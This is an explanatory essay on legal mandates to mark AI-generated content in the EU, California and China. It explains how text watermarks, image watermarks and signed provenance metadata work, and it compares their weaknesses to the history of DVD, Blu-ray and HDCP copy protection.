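# What the history of copy protection shows about mandatory marking of AI-generated content

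## What marking laws require and what copy protection was

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Several jurisdictions now require the companies behind them to mark the systems' output. A mark is any signal, attached to the content or built into it, that lets software later recognise the content as AI-generated. A marking mandate is a legal duty to add one. Some marks are provenance metadata, a signed record of origin attached to the file. Others are watermarks, which are patterns in the content's word choices, pixels or sound. A detector is software that tests for a given mark.

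Film studios, record companies and software publishers faced a related problem decades earlier. They used copy protection, also called digital rights management (DRM), to stop or limit the copying or playing of a work by technical means. These measures had to keep working after the product was sold, and industry standards and special laws supported them. They have been in use long enough to show how such schemes fare when some of the people holding the content want to remove them.

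### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only to the extent that is technically feasible given the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under this wording, a provider whose watermark a specialist can defeat has not necessarily broken the law, and much depends on whether a better solution was feasible.

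According to the European Commission's FAQ *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty binds any company that puts an AI system on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. It also applies to foreign providers if people use the output in the EU. Open-source systems are not exempt, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

A separate paragraph of Article 50 covers deployers, meaning organisations and professionals who use an AI system. They must visibly label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, and they cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark to meet this duty. According to the European Commission, someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and spreads it on social media is not a deployer and so has no duty to label it. For that content, the provider's mark is the only sign of origin that Article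 50 requires.

Article 50(2) also has exceptions. Paul Weiss (2026), another law firm, lists three: systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission's guidelines settle many borderline cases. Source code, very short strings of characters and output that passes only between machines need no mark. Faegre Drinker reports that the final guidelines count translation as standard editing but still require a mark on summaries and substantive rewrites. Providers may also omit the mark if output stays within a closed industrial or business setting and safeguards prevent foreseeable misuse.

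The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will rely on them. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, postponed the guidelines' formal adoption and application until all language versions were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now has the text in more than twenty languages.

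Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. That grace period has just ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The duty does not apply to content generated before 2 August, so a large stock of unmarked AI output will lawfully stay in circulation. When a detector finds no mark, the content could therefore be either AI output or human work.

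The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to the text of the law reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small mid-cap companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The Commission calls this role limited, but it covers the best-known chatbots, which run on their makers' own models.

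### The Code of Practice

The article does not specify which techniques a provider should use. A code of practice dated 10 June 2026 does so for companies that choose to sign it. Six independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since assessed it as adequate. Under the amending regulation, signing such a code does not create a presumption of conformity. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

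The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on providers. The Commission's list, which it keeps updating, does not include Midjourney, xAI or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The legal duty still applies to them wherever their systems fall within the Act.

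Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the premise that in most cases no single technique yet meets all four requirements of the article. For images, audio, video and text inside a structured file such as a PDF, signatories therefore apply at least two layers:

- digitally signed metadata, which records that the content is AI-generated or manipulated;
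- a watermark that people cannot perceive and that is difficult to separate from the content.

Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words, by Paul Weiss's estimate) needs no watermark either, because current techniques cannot mark it with even basic reliability. Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of their systems' output and check content against them, but only as a supplement.

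Each signatory must also provide a free detector, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. The detector must be open to the public wherever the public may come across the content. Because text watermarks can give misleading results, a provider may for now restrict its text detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, so other readers may have no way to check whether a chatbot wrote an article.

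By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that someone checking a suspicious picture does not have to try each provider's detector in turn. They can agree on a common way of sending queries, put a publicly readable signpost to the right detector in the content, run a shared detector through a consortium, or choose another solution that works comparably well. This deadline comes from the Code and binds only signatories, as Faegre Drinker presents it, although Paul Weiss lists it as a deadline under Article 50(2) itself.

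Bontcheva and colleagues set different robustness requirements for everyday handling and deliberate attack. Signatories "will ensure" that their marks and detectors are robust to typical processing, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, changes of file format, and printing and rescanning. The list is demanding, especially for text, because it also includes paraphrasing and repeated translation, which replace the word choices that make up a text watermark. For malicious behaviour, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content, signatories specifically commit to assessing how well the marks hold up against plausible threats. A general clause also asks for performance to hold under attack "to the extent technically feasible". No figure defines success in either case, and signatories test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

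The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's guidance page for prospective signatories, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. That is slow for a field in which new attacks can appear at any time, although the drafters encourage signatories to update their own threat assessments frequently.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942, passed in 2024) is narrower. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content that gives, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, again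 as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer users an optional visible label and give the public a free detector. Those that license their systems to others must require licensees to keep the marking capability, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, delayed these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the European article began to apply. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

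China moved first when the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. They give service providers both of the duties that European law splits between providers and deployers. Service providers must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, and an implicit label to the file's metadata. The implicit label records that the content is synthetic, which provider it came from, and a reference number. The agencies encourage watermarks but do not require them, so the compulsory machine-readable mark is lost when software discards a file's metadata. A provider may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then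 keep records for at least six months.

All three regimes place the main burden on the company that runs the generator and require a mark that software can read. They differ in how durable the mark must be. California's standard is the strictest on paper, and the European standard depends on the state of the art. The Chinese measures barely address the durability of the metadata label, although they forbid malicious removal.

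### Copy protection

Copy protection was meant to stop home copying. From the late 1970s, software publishers altered their floppy disks so that ordinary copying programs failed on them. Film studios feared the video recorder, and Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax machine, but they could not get rid of the recorders through copyright law alone. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that taping a broadcast to watch it later was fair use and that Sony could go on selling the machines.

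Copying analogue tape was limited by quality, since each generation of copies looked and sounded worse than the one before. Digital formats removed that limit because a copy of a copy is identical to the original. Once home internet connections were fast enough, one person's copy could supply millions of others. Record companies and studios therefore wanted controls in the formats and the players before they released their catalogues in digital form.

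Those controls took several forms. On DVDs, which came out in 1996, the studios encrypted the film and gave the keys only to licensed makers of players. Other schemes placed a small flag in the recording to indicate whether a compliant recorder was allowed to copy it. Still others hid a watermark in the sound or picture for devices to detect. Today's marks descend directly from these watermarks. In their glossary, Bontcheva and colleagues list anti-piracy first among the past uses of watermarking.

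Lawmakers backed these measures in stages. In 1992 the US Congress required digital audio recorders for home use to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. A 1996 treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, obliges its parties to provide legal remedies against circumvention, which means defeating a technical protection measure. The United States followed with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and the European Union with a directive in 2001. Where the technology failed, rights holders could then sue the people who broke it or supplied the tools.

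### The shared problem and the difference

Copy protection and marking both depend on a lock or signal that must survive in the hands of people who may want to remove it. The buyer of a DVD owned the disc and the player and could examine both at leisure. A person who generates an image likewise has the file on their own machine and can edit it as often as they like without the provider seeing.

Copy protection blocks an action, while a mark only provides information. A marked image can be opened, printed and shared like any other, so most people who have one have little reason to tamper with the mark, and many will never know it is there. A copy-protected disc gave every buyer who wanted a backup or a copy for the car a reason to look for a way around the protection. This difference should count in favour of marking. But a mark has no effect unless somebody checks for it, and its failure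 is harder to detect. A user whose copying program is blocked knows that a protection exists, while a reader who sees an unmarked image cannot know whether a person made it, the generator never marked it, or someone removed the mark.

A mark's effectiveness depends a good deal on who handles the content. An ordinary user does not try to remove a mark but may damage it through everyday editing and sharing, such as cropping a generated picture and sending it through a messaging service that compresses it. A determined adversary will spend time, money or skill to get past the mark. They may avoid marking altogether by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machine with marking switched off. They may also alter marked content until the detector no longer finds the mark (removal), or put a valid-looking mark on content that should not carry one (forgery).

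Ordinary users and adversaries differ in whether they make an effort to evade detection, not in whether their intentions are good. A fraudster who posts a generated photograph unaltered is an ordinary user in this sense, and the mark may well expose the fraud. A student who rewrites a chatbot's essay to get it past a detector is an adversary, if a modest one. Once someone skilled has packaged an attack as a simple program, other people can become adversaries with very little time, money or skill.

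## How marks in AI output are made and detected

### Text watermarks

A chatbot's answer cannot carry metadata, so a provider that wants to mark it has to do so through the choice of words. This is possible because language models choose words partly at random. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. "Berlin" gets almost all the probability after "The capital of Germany is", but "grey" and "overcast" may be about equally likely after "The weather today was cold and", so a random number determines which one appears.

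Anthropic marks the text of its Claude models by generating that random number from a secret key and the few words before the choice, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company compares this to a board game whose players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays as before, but someone who knows the digits and sees the list of moves can later work out that they probably came from pi.

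Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, the method Google uses for its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set it out in full. In their experiments the software chose each token in three steps:

1. It put the key and the last four tokens through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. This number is the seed.
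2. From the seed it gave every candidate token a series of scores, each 0 or 1, as if by tossing coins.
3. It drew a set of candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and ran a knockout tournament. In the first round the token with the higher first score won each pair, in the second round the second score decided, and so on. Ties went at random. The overall winner became the next token of the text.

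A tournament of three rounds starts with eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates if the software drew them all. They therefore also give a faster, equivalent calculation. On a small Google model, the watermark raised the time per token by 0.57%. Anthropic describes its own version only in outline, so details such as the number of rounds may differ.

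The mark need not change how often each word appears. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%, and the tournament has a single round with two candidates. Both candidates are "grey" 49% of the time and both are "overcast" 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% there is one of each, and over many different seeds each word wins half of those matches. "Grey" therefore comes out 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, matching the model's original probability. This works only if each match has two candidates. Matches between three or more give a stronger mark, but they shift the word frequencies and reduce quality somewhat.

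Anthropic says Claude's watermark has no lasting preference for particular words. It may favour "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next, depending on the preceding words, and it will not introduce a word like "nubilous" that the model would almost certainly not have used otherwise. Some press reports say instead that Claude's key steers the model towards a list of favoured words, which fits a different design, the green-list method. Cao (2025) explains in *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* that this method raises the probability of a subset of "green" tokens that depends on the key, and the detector checks whether a text contains unusually many of them.

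To test whether marking affects quality, Dathathri and colleagues at Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses to real users. The rate of thumbs-up feedback differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down feedback by 0.02%, both well within chance. In a smaller trial, raters who saw marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference. A subtler drawback is that answers to the same question vary less when they are marked.

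### Testing a text for the pattern

The tournament favours tokens with a score of 1, so marked text contains more 1s than chance would produce. A detector that has the key can recompute every seed from the text itself, look up the scores of the tokens that follow, and take the average:

Score = (1 / mT) × the sum of all the scores

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and m is the number of rounds, so each token contributes m scores. The detector compares the result with a threshold. It doesn't need the language model or the user's prompt. Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, sees this as the main reason for the tournament. A simpler use of the seed would mark the text equally well, but the provider would have to rerun the model to check for the mark.

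In the simplest case, a tournament with a single round, each token scores 0 or 1, and unmarked text averages 0.5. The average for marked text depends on how often the two candidates in a match are different words. If they are the same word, the tournament has no effect and the average stays at 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average rises to 0.75. In an example from Raschka's lecture, the model gives four words probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Two draws from that list differ about 64% of the time, which gives an average score of 0.66.

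Suppose marked text averages 0.65 per token. Over 200 tokens, its expected total is 130, against 100 for unmarked text. The unmarked total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼) = √50, or about 7. The expected marked total is therefore z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations above the unmarked average, a level that well under one in 10,000 unmarked texts would reach. The table compares this example with a shorter text and a partly rewritten one. Its last column assumes a threshold at which 1% of unmarked texts are wrongly flagged.

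| Text | Expected total if unmarked | Expected total if marked | z | Marked texts the detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | about 98% |
| 60 tokens | 30 | 39 | 2.3 | about half |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten | 100 | 115 | 2.1 | about 40% |

The rewritten text does worse than the short one, even though it still has 100 marked tokens, because the 100 new tokens add noise but no signal. The real loss would be somewhat larger because each seed depends on the preceding tokens, so a new word also spoils the scores of the next few words.

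A working detector does better than this example on the same text because every extra round adds evidence. The gain shrinks with each round, since each uses up some of the remaining freedom of choice. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a scoring function that weights the evidence more effectively than a plain average, and they allowed the detector to return no verdict when the score is inconclusive. Even with these improvements, detection still depends on the length of the text.

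Providers use the same key to make the mark and to test for it, and they guard it closely. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a text detector in private preview, open to the kinds of expert that the EU code lists and to some business customers with their own duties under the Act. Commercial services that claim to spot AI writing have no key and instead look for habits of style, such as a word that chatbots overuse. Dathathri and colleagues point out that such tools can wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated more often than other people's.

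### Short texts, code and light edits

With an average score of 0.65, z is 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens. A text has to be four times as long to double z, and z reaches 4 at about 180 tokens. Because z rises gradually with length, a rule that exempts short texts has to set a cutoff where there is no natural threshold.

The EU code sets its threshold at 200 tokens because of the reliability of current techniques, and Bontcheva and colleagues expect it to fall as methods improve. Bontcheva has also defended the threshold on grounds of quality. In an interview relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), she said that watermarking harms only very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. The two reasons are compatible, since a provider could make the mark in a 60-token answer easier to detect by letting it distort the choice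 of words, but the answer would then read worse. The worked example shows why a figure near 200 is plausible, although the drafters did not derive it that way and a different average score would give a different figure.

To carry a detectable watermark, a text must be long enough and leave the model a real choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where "Mathematica" is the only right word after "Principia", so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Computer code also leaves little freedom, since a different symbol may break the program, although comments and some names can vary. If such constraints lower the average score from 0.65 to 0.55, z over 200 tokens falls from 4.2 to 1.4, and reaching a z of 4 takes 1,600 tokens instead of 180. Exempting only short texts therefore misses part of the problem, because a long list of dates may carry less of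 a mark than a short anecdote.

Proofreading leaves the weakest trace. If Claude corrects ten tokens in a 200-token text, it has practically no choice but to copy the writer's other 190. The expected total is then 101.5, compared with 100 for unmarked text, which gives a z of about 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word.

Watermarking may become harder as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next token, as do models trained on human feedback. This leaves fewer choices in which to embed a watermark.

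### Images, sound and video

Pictures and recordings have far more room for a watermark. A one-megapixel image contains three million colour values, and small changes to them are invisible. Watermarks in these media can therefore carry a message, a string of bits usually called the payload.

Cao's survey describes the scheme as three functions. An encoder takes the content, a secret key and the payload, and returns marked content that looks or sounds the same. A decoder takes the marked content and the key, and reads the payload back. A verifier decides whether the decoded payload is valid. Compression or cropping may flip some of the payload's bits, so engineers measure robustness by the bit error rate, the share of bits decoded incorrectly.

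A decoder can misread a few bits and still detect the mark. Suppose the payload has 64 bits and the decoder reads 58 of them correctly. If the bits it reads from an unmarked picture are random, at least 58 would match by chance in about one picture in 220 billion. As with text, many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong one, but an ordinary photograph, unlike a paragraph, has room to repeat each bit many times.

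Where the bits are hidden in the content determines what they survive. The oldest methods change the least significant digit of selected pixel values, which is easy to do, but compression, filtering and added noise readily destroy the bits. Other methods first convert the picture into coarse and fine patterns, as the JPEG format does, and hide the payload in patterns of medium fineness, because changes to the coarsest patterns would be visible and compression discards the finest. Audio watermarks work similarly, and some add a faint waveform to the recording. A video has many frames, so the encoder can repeat the payload across them.

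Newer systems use machine learning to decide where to hide the mark. Developers train one neural network to embed the payload and another to read it, and damage the content in between so that both learn to cope with typical edits. Cao's two main examples are Google's SynthID for images, which shares its name with the text method, and Meta's Stable Signature, which builds the mark into the image generator itself. Bontcheva and colleagues allow marking either during generation or afterwards with separate software. They encourage companies that supply models to build marking into the model, so that businesses building products on it don't have to add their own.

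A payload may record only that a provider's system made the content, or it may hold a serial number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere, as California's law allows. Claude's text watermark has no such payload. It gives evidence of whether one particular key was used, and Anthropic states that nobody can trace it to a user, an organisation or a conversation.

The second draft of the EU code required images, audio and video to carry a watermark that the public could read without going through the provider, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The final text keeps this kind of watermark only as one of several ways to make detectors interoperable.

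### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata puts the mark in a signed record attached to the file, without changing the content itself. Most of the industry follows the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and calls the records Content Credentials. Camera makers and photo editors use the same standard for ordinary pictures.

The record contains information such as which program made the file, when, and whether AI was involved. It also contains a hash of the content, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The program signs all this with a private key and attaches a certificate that names the key's owner. To check the file, a reader's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. An editing program that supports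 the standard can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, which preserves the file's history.

This mark is much easier to check than a watermark because a private key signs it and a public key verifies it. The public key can test signatures but not produce them, so providers can give it to everyone. Anthropic attaches a Content Credential when Claude produces a PNG, JPEG or other supported file, and any C2PA-aware tool can read it. A valid signature also gives a definite result, with no z-score or minimum length.

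Its weakness is that the record sits beside the content. If someone changes the picture and leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. But if someone removes the record, no check fails, because what remains is a normal file with no history. This can happen by accident. Anthropic lists re-saving, converting to another format and taking a screenshot among the ways a file loses its metadata. How often this happens before a file reaches a reader matters a great deal for ordinary users.

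Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, compared the methods available for text and concluded that none meets every requirement of Article 50. Outsiders cannot forge signed metadata, but it comes off easily. Watermarks are harder to remove, so an outsider can change what a text says while the mark stays in place and points to the provider. Using both helps, since a watermark can still identify a picture that has lost its metadata. But Puccetti warns that an adversary can remove the metadata and then alter the watermarked text, so that the weaker of the two marks attributes words to the provider that its system never wrote.

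### What a positive result proves

Detecting Claude's watermark shows at most that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. Anthropic concedes that the result cannot separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". If a scholar writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English text will carry a full-strength mark, though every idea in it is the scholar's. The Next Web (2026) describes the watermark as marking what Claude touched, not what it wrote. Someone may also have changed the text since, or pasted a marked passage into a longer human-written one.

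A z-score of 4.2 means that unmarked text would rarely score so high. People can easily mistake it for the probability that this text came from Claude, which also depends on how common marked text is among all the text they check.

A valid Content Credential is stronger but narrower evidence: it proves that the holder of a certain key signed this exact file. The statements in the record are only as trustworthy as that signer. In Claude's case, the signed claim is that Claude made or processed the file, and processing can be as slight as a change of format. An image watermark shows that the payload is present, but not whether the generator invented the whole scene or removed a lamp post from a real photograph, unless the provider recorded the difference. Because these marks establish such different things, Bontcheva and colleagues require detectors to report, where technically feasible, whether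 a result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else.

A mark does not show whether the content is true, since a marked summary of a court judgment may be accurate and an unmarked photograph may be staged.

A negative result proves very little. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not mark text reliably in some configurations, so even a long, unedited text by Claude may lack a clear mark. Anthropic's detector also cannot recognise the output of other companies' models, which use different keys and perhaps different methods. A teacher who checks an essay and gets the result "no Claude watermark found" therefore still cannot tell whether the student or a chatbot wrote it.

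## Where the secret is kept in players, AI services and downloadable models

Watermarks and copy protection both depend on a secret key. In ordinary encryption, two people share a key, and a stranger who intercepts their message does not have it. In copy protection, the studio wants to keep the key from the customer, but the customer's player must contain everything needed to decrypt the film so that the customer can watch it. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security textbook (Anderson, 2020), describes the owner of a PC as the "enemy" from the seller's point of view.

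### DVDs: a key in every player

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted DVDs. Matsushita and Toshiba presented it and the film studios adopted it in 1996, according to the Southern District of New York's trial court decision in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, a lawsuit over the system. The studios' first DVDs reached consumers early the next year.

Each disc held the encrypted film and the keys to it, which were also encrypted. One of these, the disc key, was stored in 409 copies, each encrypted with a different player key. A player decrypted one copy with its own player key, then used the disc key to decrypt the title keys, and the title keys to decrypt the film. Hundreds of manufacturers received player keys under licences that required them to keep the keys secret.

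Some of the licensed players were programs for ordinary PCs. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew only online took one of these programs apart and found the player keys and the decryption method, according to the appeal decision in the same case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Newman, 2001). Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted a film on a DVD and copied it to a hard disk. He said he wanted to watch DVDs under Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player at the time. The trial judge doubted that account, but Anderson thinks someone would have written such a program sooner or later. Linux developers publish their code, and the secrecy rules for player software did not allow that, so to watch DVDs Linux users had to either break CSS or switch to Windows.

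The designers of CSS had expected a few keys to leak. The studios could leave the matching versions of the disc key off new discs, so that players with a leaked key could not play them but all other players could. But the cipher was too weak for this to help. To satisfy American export rules, its keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities. Design faults cut the effective length to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try in a moment. In November 1999 Frank Stevenson published an analysis that let anyone work out all the other player keys, so the studios had no safe keys left. A new system would have needed new players, and by the time of the trial more than five million American households already owned a DVD player.

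The studios kept CSS and turned to the courts. Losing the secret did not ruin the DVD business it was meant to protect. Anderson reports that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVDs.

### Blu-ray: replacing keys that leak

Withdrawing trust from a leaked key is called revocation, and pay-TV companies had worked out how to do it on a large scale. Each subscriber had a smartcard that held the keys. In one system that Anderson describes, the cards sat at the ends of a branching tree, and each card knew the keys for every branch between itself and the top. To shut out one card, the operator replaced only the keys on that card's path and sent the new ones in a form that cards on the neighbouring branches could read. A tree with 24 levels has room for more than 16 million cards. At two messages per level, an operator with ten million customers could change the master key for all but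 one of them with 48 messages.

Revocation suits television because the operator encrypts each broadcast afresh, so a stolen key revoked tonight cannot decrypt tomorrow's match. It suits discs less well because their encryption cannot be changed after they are pressed.

HD DVD and Blu-ray discs went on sale in 2006 with a system called AACS, which combined a much stronger cipher with revocation. Every player had a few hundred device keys, from which it could calculate billions of processing keys. The disc carried many copies of the film's title key, each locked with a different processing key, and the player looked for one it could open. If a player's device keys leaked, the authority that ran AACS could revoke them by changing the data on future discs so that the player would calculate a wrong key, according to the AACS documentation quoted in BetaNews' *HD DVD User Claims to Have Bypassed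 AACS Encryption*.

The cipher was not broken, but a program that plays a disc must have the key in the computer's memory while it runs, and people began finding keys there in late 2006. At first they found title keys, each of which opens a single film. In February 2007 someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key that opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market.

It could do so because the authority had not used its own safeguards, as researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) found in *AACS*. All existing discs seemed to use the same 512 processing keys, although the system allowed a different set for each disc. With different sets, Arnezami would have had to extract many keys to open as many films, and each one would have helped the authority work out which player the keys came from. The single key narrowed the search only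 to about 0.2% of possible players. The researchers found no disc that used the system's main tracing feature, and could not explain why.

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) describes the authority's response in April 2007, in which the makers of the affected programs issued free updates with new keys. Shutting out the programs instead would have left law-abiding customers unable to play new discs. The makers also had to restructure the software to keep attackers from repeating the same search. This took months, and studios reportedly postponed some releases to wait for it. The first films that needed the new keys came out on 22 May, but someone had already broken their copy protection on 17 May.

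The authority kept revoking keys, and attackers kept finding new ones in places such as software updates and the PlayStation 3's built-in software, according to *Full AACSess*, a talk announcement from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Each revocation protected only discs pressed afterwards.

For 4K discs the authority introduced a second version, AACS2, with a secret specification. On a PC, only one program could play these discs, and only on certain Intel processors with an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes breaking into the enclave on an outdated machine and extracting AACS2 keys. The program's maker knew that such machines were vulnerable but still let them play discs, because it could not practically make every customer update the computer's basic software. As in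 2007, blocking the vulnerable players would have shut out paying customers.

### HDCP: one key that makes all the others

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains how it works:

1. A central authority holds a secret master key, which is a table of numbers.
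2. Every device has a public key. The authority uses the master key to calculate the matching private key, and the manufacturer builds both into the device.
3. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys. Each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same number, which they use to encrypt the video.

A toy version shows why the two results agree. Let the master key be a table with the rows (2, 5) and (5, 1), the player's public key (1, 2) and the television's (3, 1). The authority multiplies the table by each public key:

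Player's private key = (2×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 1×2) = (12, 7)

Television's private key = (2×3 + 5×1, 5×3 + 1×1) = (11, 16)

The player then calculates 12×3 + 7×1 = 43, and the television calculates 11×1 + 16×2 = 43. The results match because the table is symmetric, with the same number at top right and bottom left.

The same arithmetic makes the system weak, because each private key reveals simple equations about the master key. Someone who extracts both private keys in the example has four equations for the table's three unknown numbers and can solve them. The real table is far larger, but in 2001 Crosby and colleagues showed that the keys from a modest number of customers' devices would be enough to reconstruct it.

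In September 2010 someone posted the HDCP master key online, apparently just as Crosby and colleagues had predicted. Intel confirmed that the key was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Revocation could not repair the damage, because anyone with the master key can calculate valid keys for a device that never existed, and can calculate another set if the authority blocks those.

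According to TechSpot, Intel replied that several hundred licensed manufacturers would keep using HDCP and that the law offered remedies against anyone who sold a device based on the leak. A report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) expected less piracy than after DeCSS, because using the HDCP key would take custom hardware and not just a program. Princeton CITP also expected consumers to notice little. It thought HDCP had been useful mainly for controlling the electronics market, and that the big manufacturers had no reason to give up their licences. A broken system can therefore still influence established companies even though it no longer stops anyone else.

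### AI services keep the key at home

With a hosted AI service, the model and the watermark key stay on the provider's servers and the user receives only the finished text or picture, so there is no player to take apart. Software publishers have also moved programs onto their own servers, so users never have a program to copy. In 2008 Anderson suggested that running software as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection, and in 2020 he reported that the industry had largely adopted this approach.

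The way CSS and AACS lost their keys therefore does not apply to Claude or Gemini. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* reports that Anthropic applies Claude's mark in its apps, in its developer interface and on partners' cloud platforms. A company that builds a product on Claude gets text that already carries the mark, so it has no marking code of its own to switch off.

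A key on a server can still leak through a dishonest employee, a break-in or carelessness. Anderson describes how a pay-TV operator lost its master keys through a used computer. The computer's new owner restored deleted files that made up the operator's whole subscriber management system. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a subscriber's card and ignored commands to switch itself off. But leaks like this need an accident or a crime at one company, whereas any of millions of DVD customers could try to break the protection at home.

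A provider could also recreate the DVD problem by releasing its detector as a downloadable program. The detector for a text watermark needs the key, so the key would be on every user's machine, however well the program hid it. The provider can avoid this by running the detector itself and returning only the result. The EU code's plans for interoperable detectors involve the same choice. With a common way of sending queries, each company can keep its own key, while a shared detector run by a consortium could put several companies' keys in one place.

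Checking Content Credentials doesn't require a secret, since anyone can verify the signature with a public key. But the private key still has to be wherever the signing happens. When a camera does the signing, the key is once again in a device the customer holds.

### Open-weight models put the user in charge

Someone who downloads an open-weight model also runs the software that picks each word using the model's probabilities. In SynthID-Text and similar methods, that software, not the model, adds the watermark. InfoQ notes that engineers who host the weights themselves fully control this step. They can therefore leave the watermark out.

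Removing the watermark from a downloadable model is easier than breaking the copy protection on a DVD. A DVD player could not show the film without a key, so Johansen had to find one before his program was of any use. A language model works just as well without the watermark, and the user needs no secret to run it. A closer precedent is 1980s PC software that checked for an original disk or a plug-in device before it would run. Anderson describes the general attack, in which hobbyists removed every call to the checking routine, after which the program worked normally and was often more reliable. Publishers could prevent this only by putting some essential part of the program where the customer could not copy it. A company that publishes a model's weights lets users copy the essential part.

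Under the European marking duty, a business that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights has to mark the chatbot's output, and it can do so with the text watermarking code that Google has released for anyone to use. But the duty does little to constrain a person who runs the same weights at home and posts the results under their own name. California requires a provider to withdraw the licence of anyone who disables marking, but this also has limited effect, because a downloaded copy keeps working without a licence.

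How much unmarked output this allows depends partly on how good the downloadable models are. The best of them now trail the best hosted models by months rather than years. That gap hardly matters for fake product reviews, school essays or misleading news items, which do not need the best model available.

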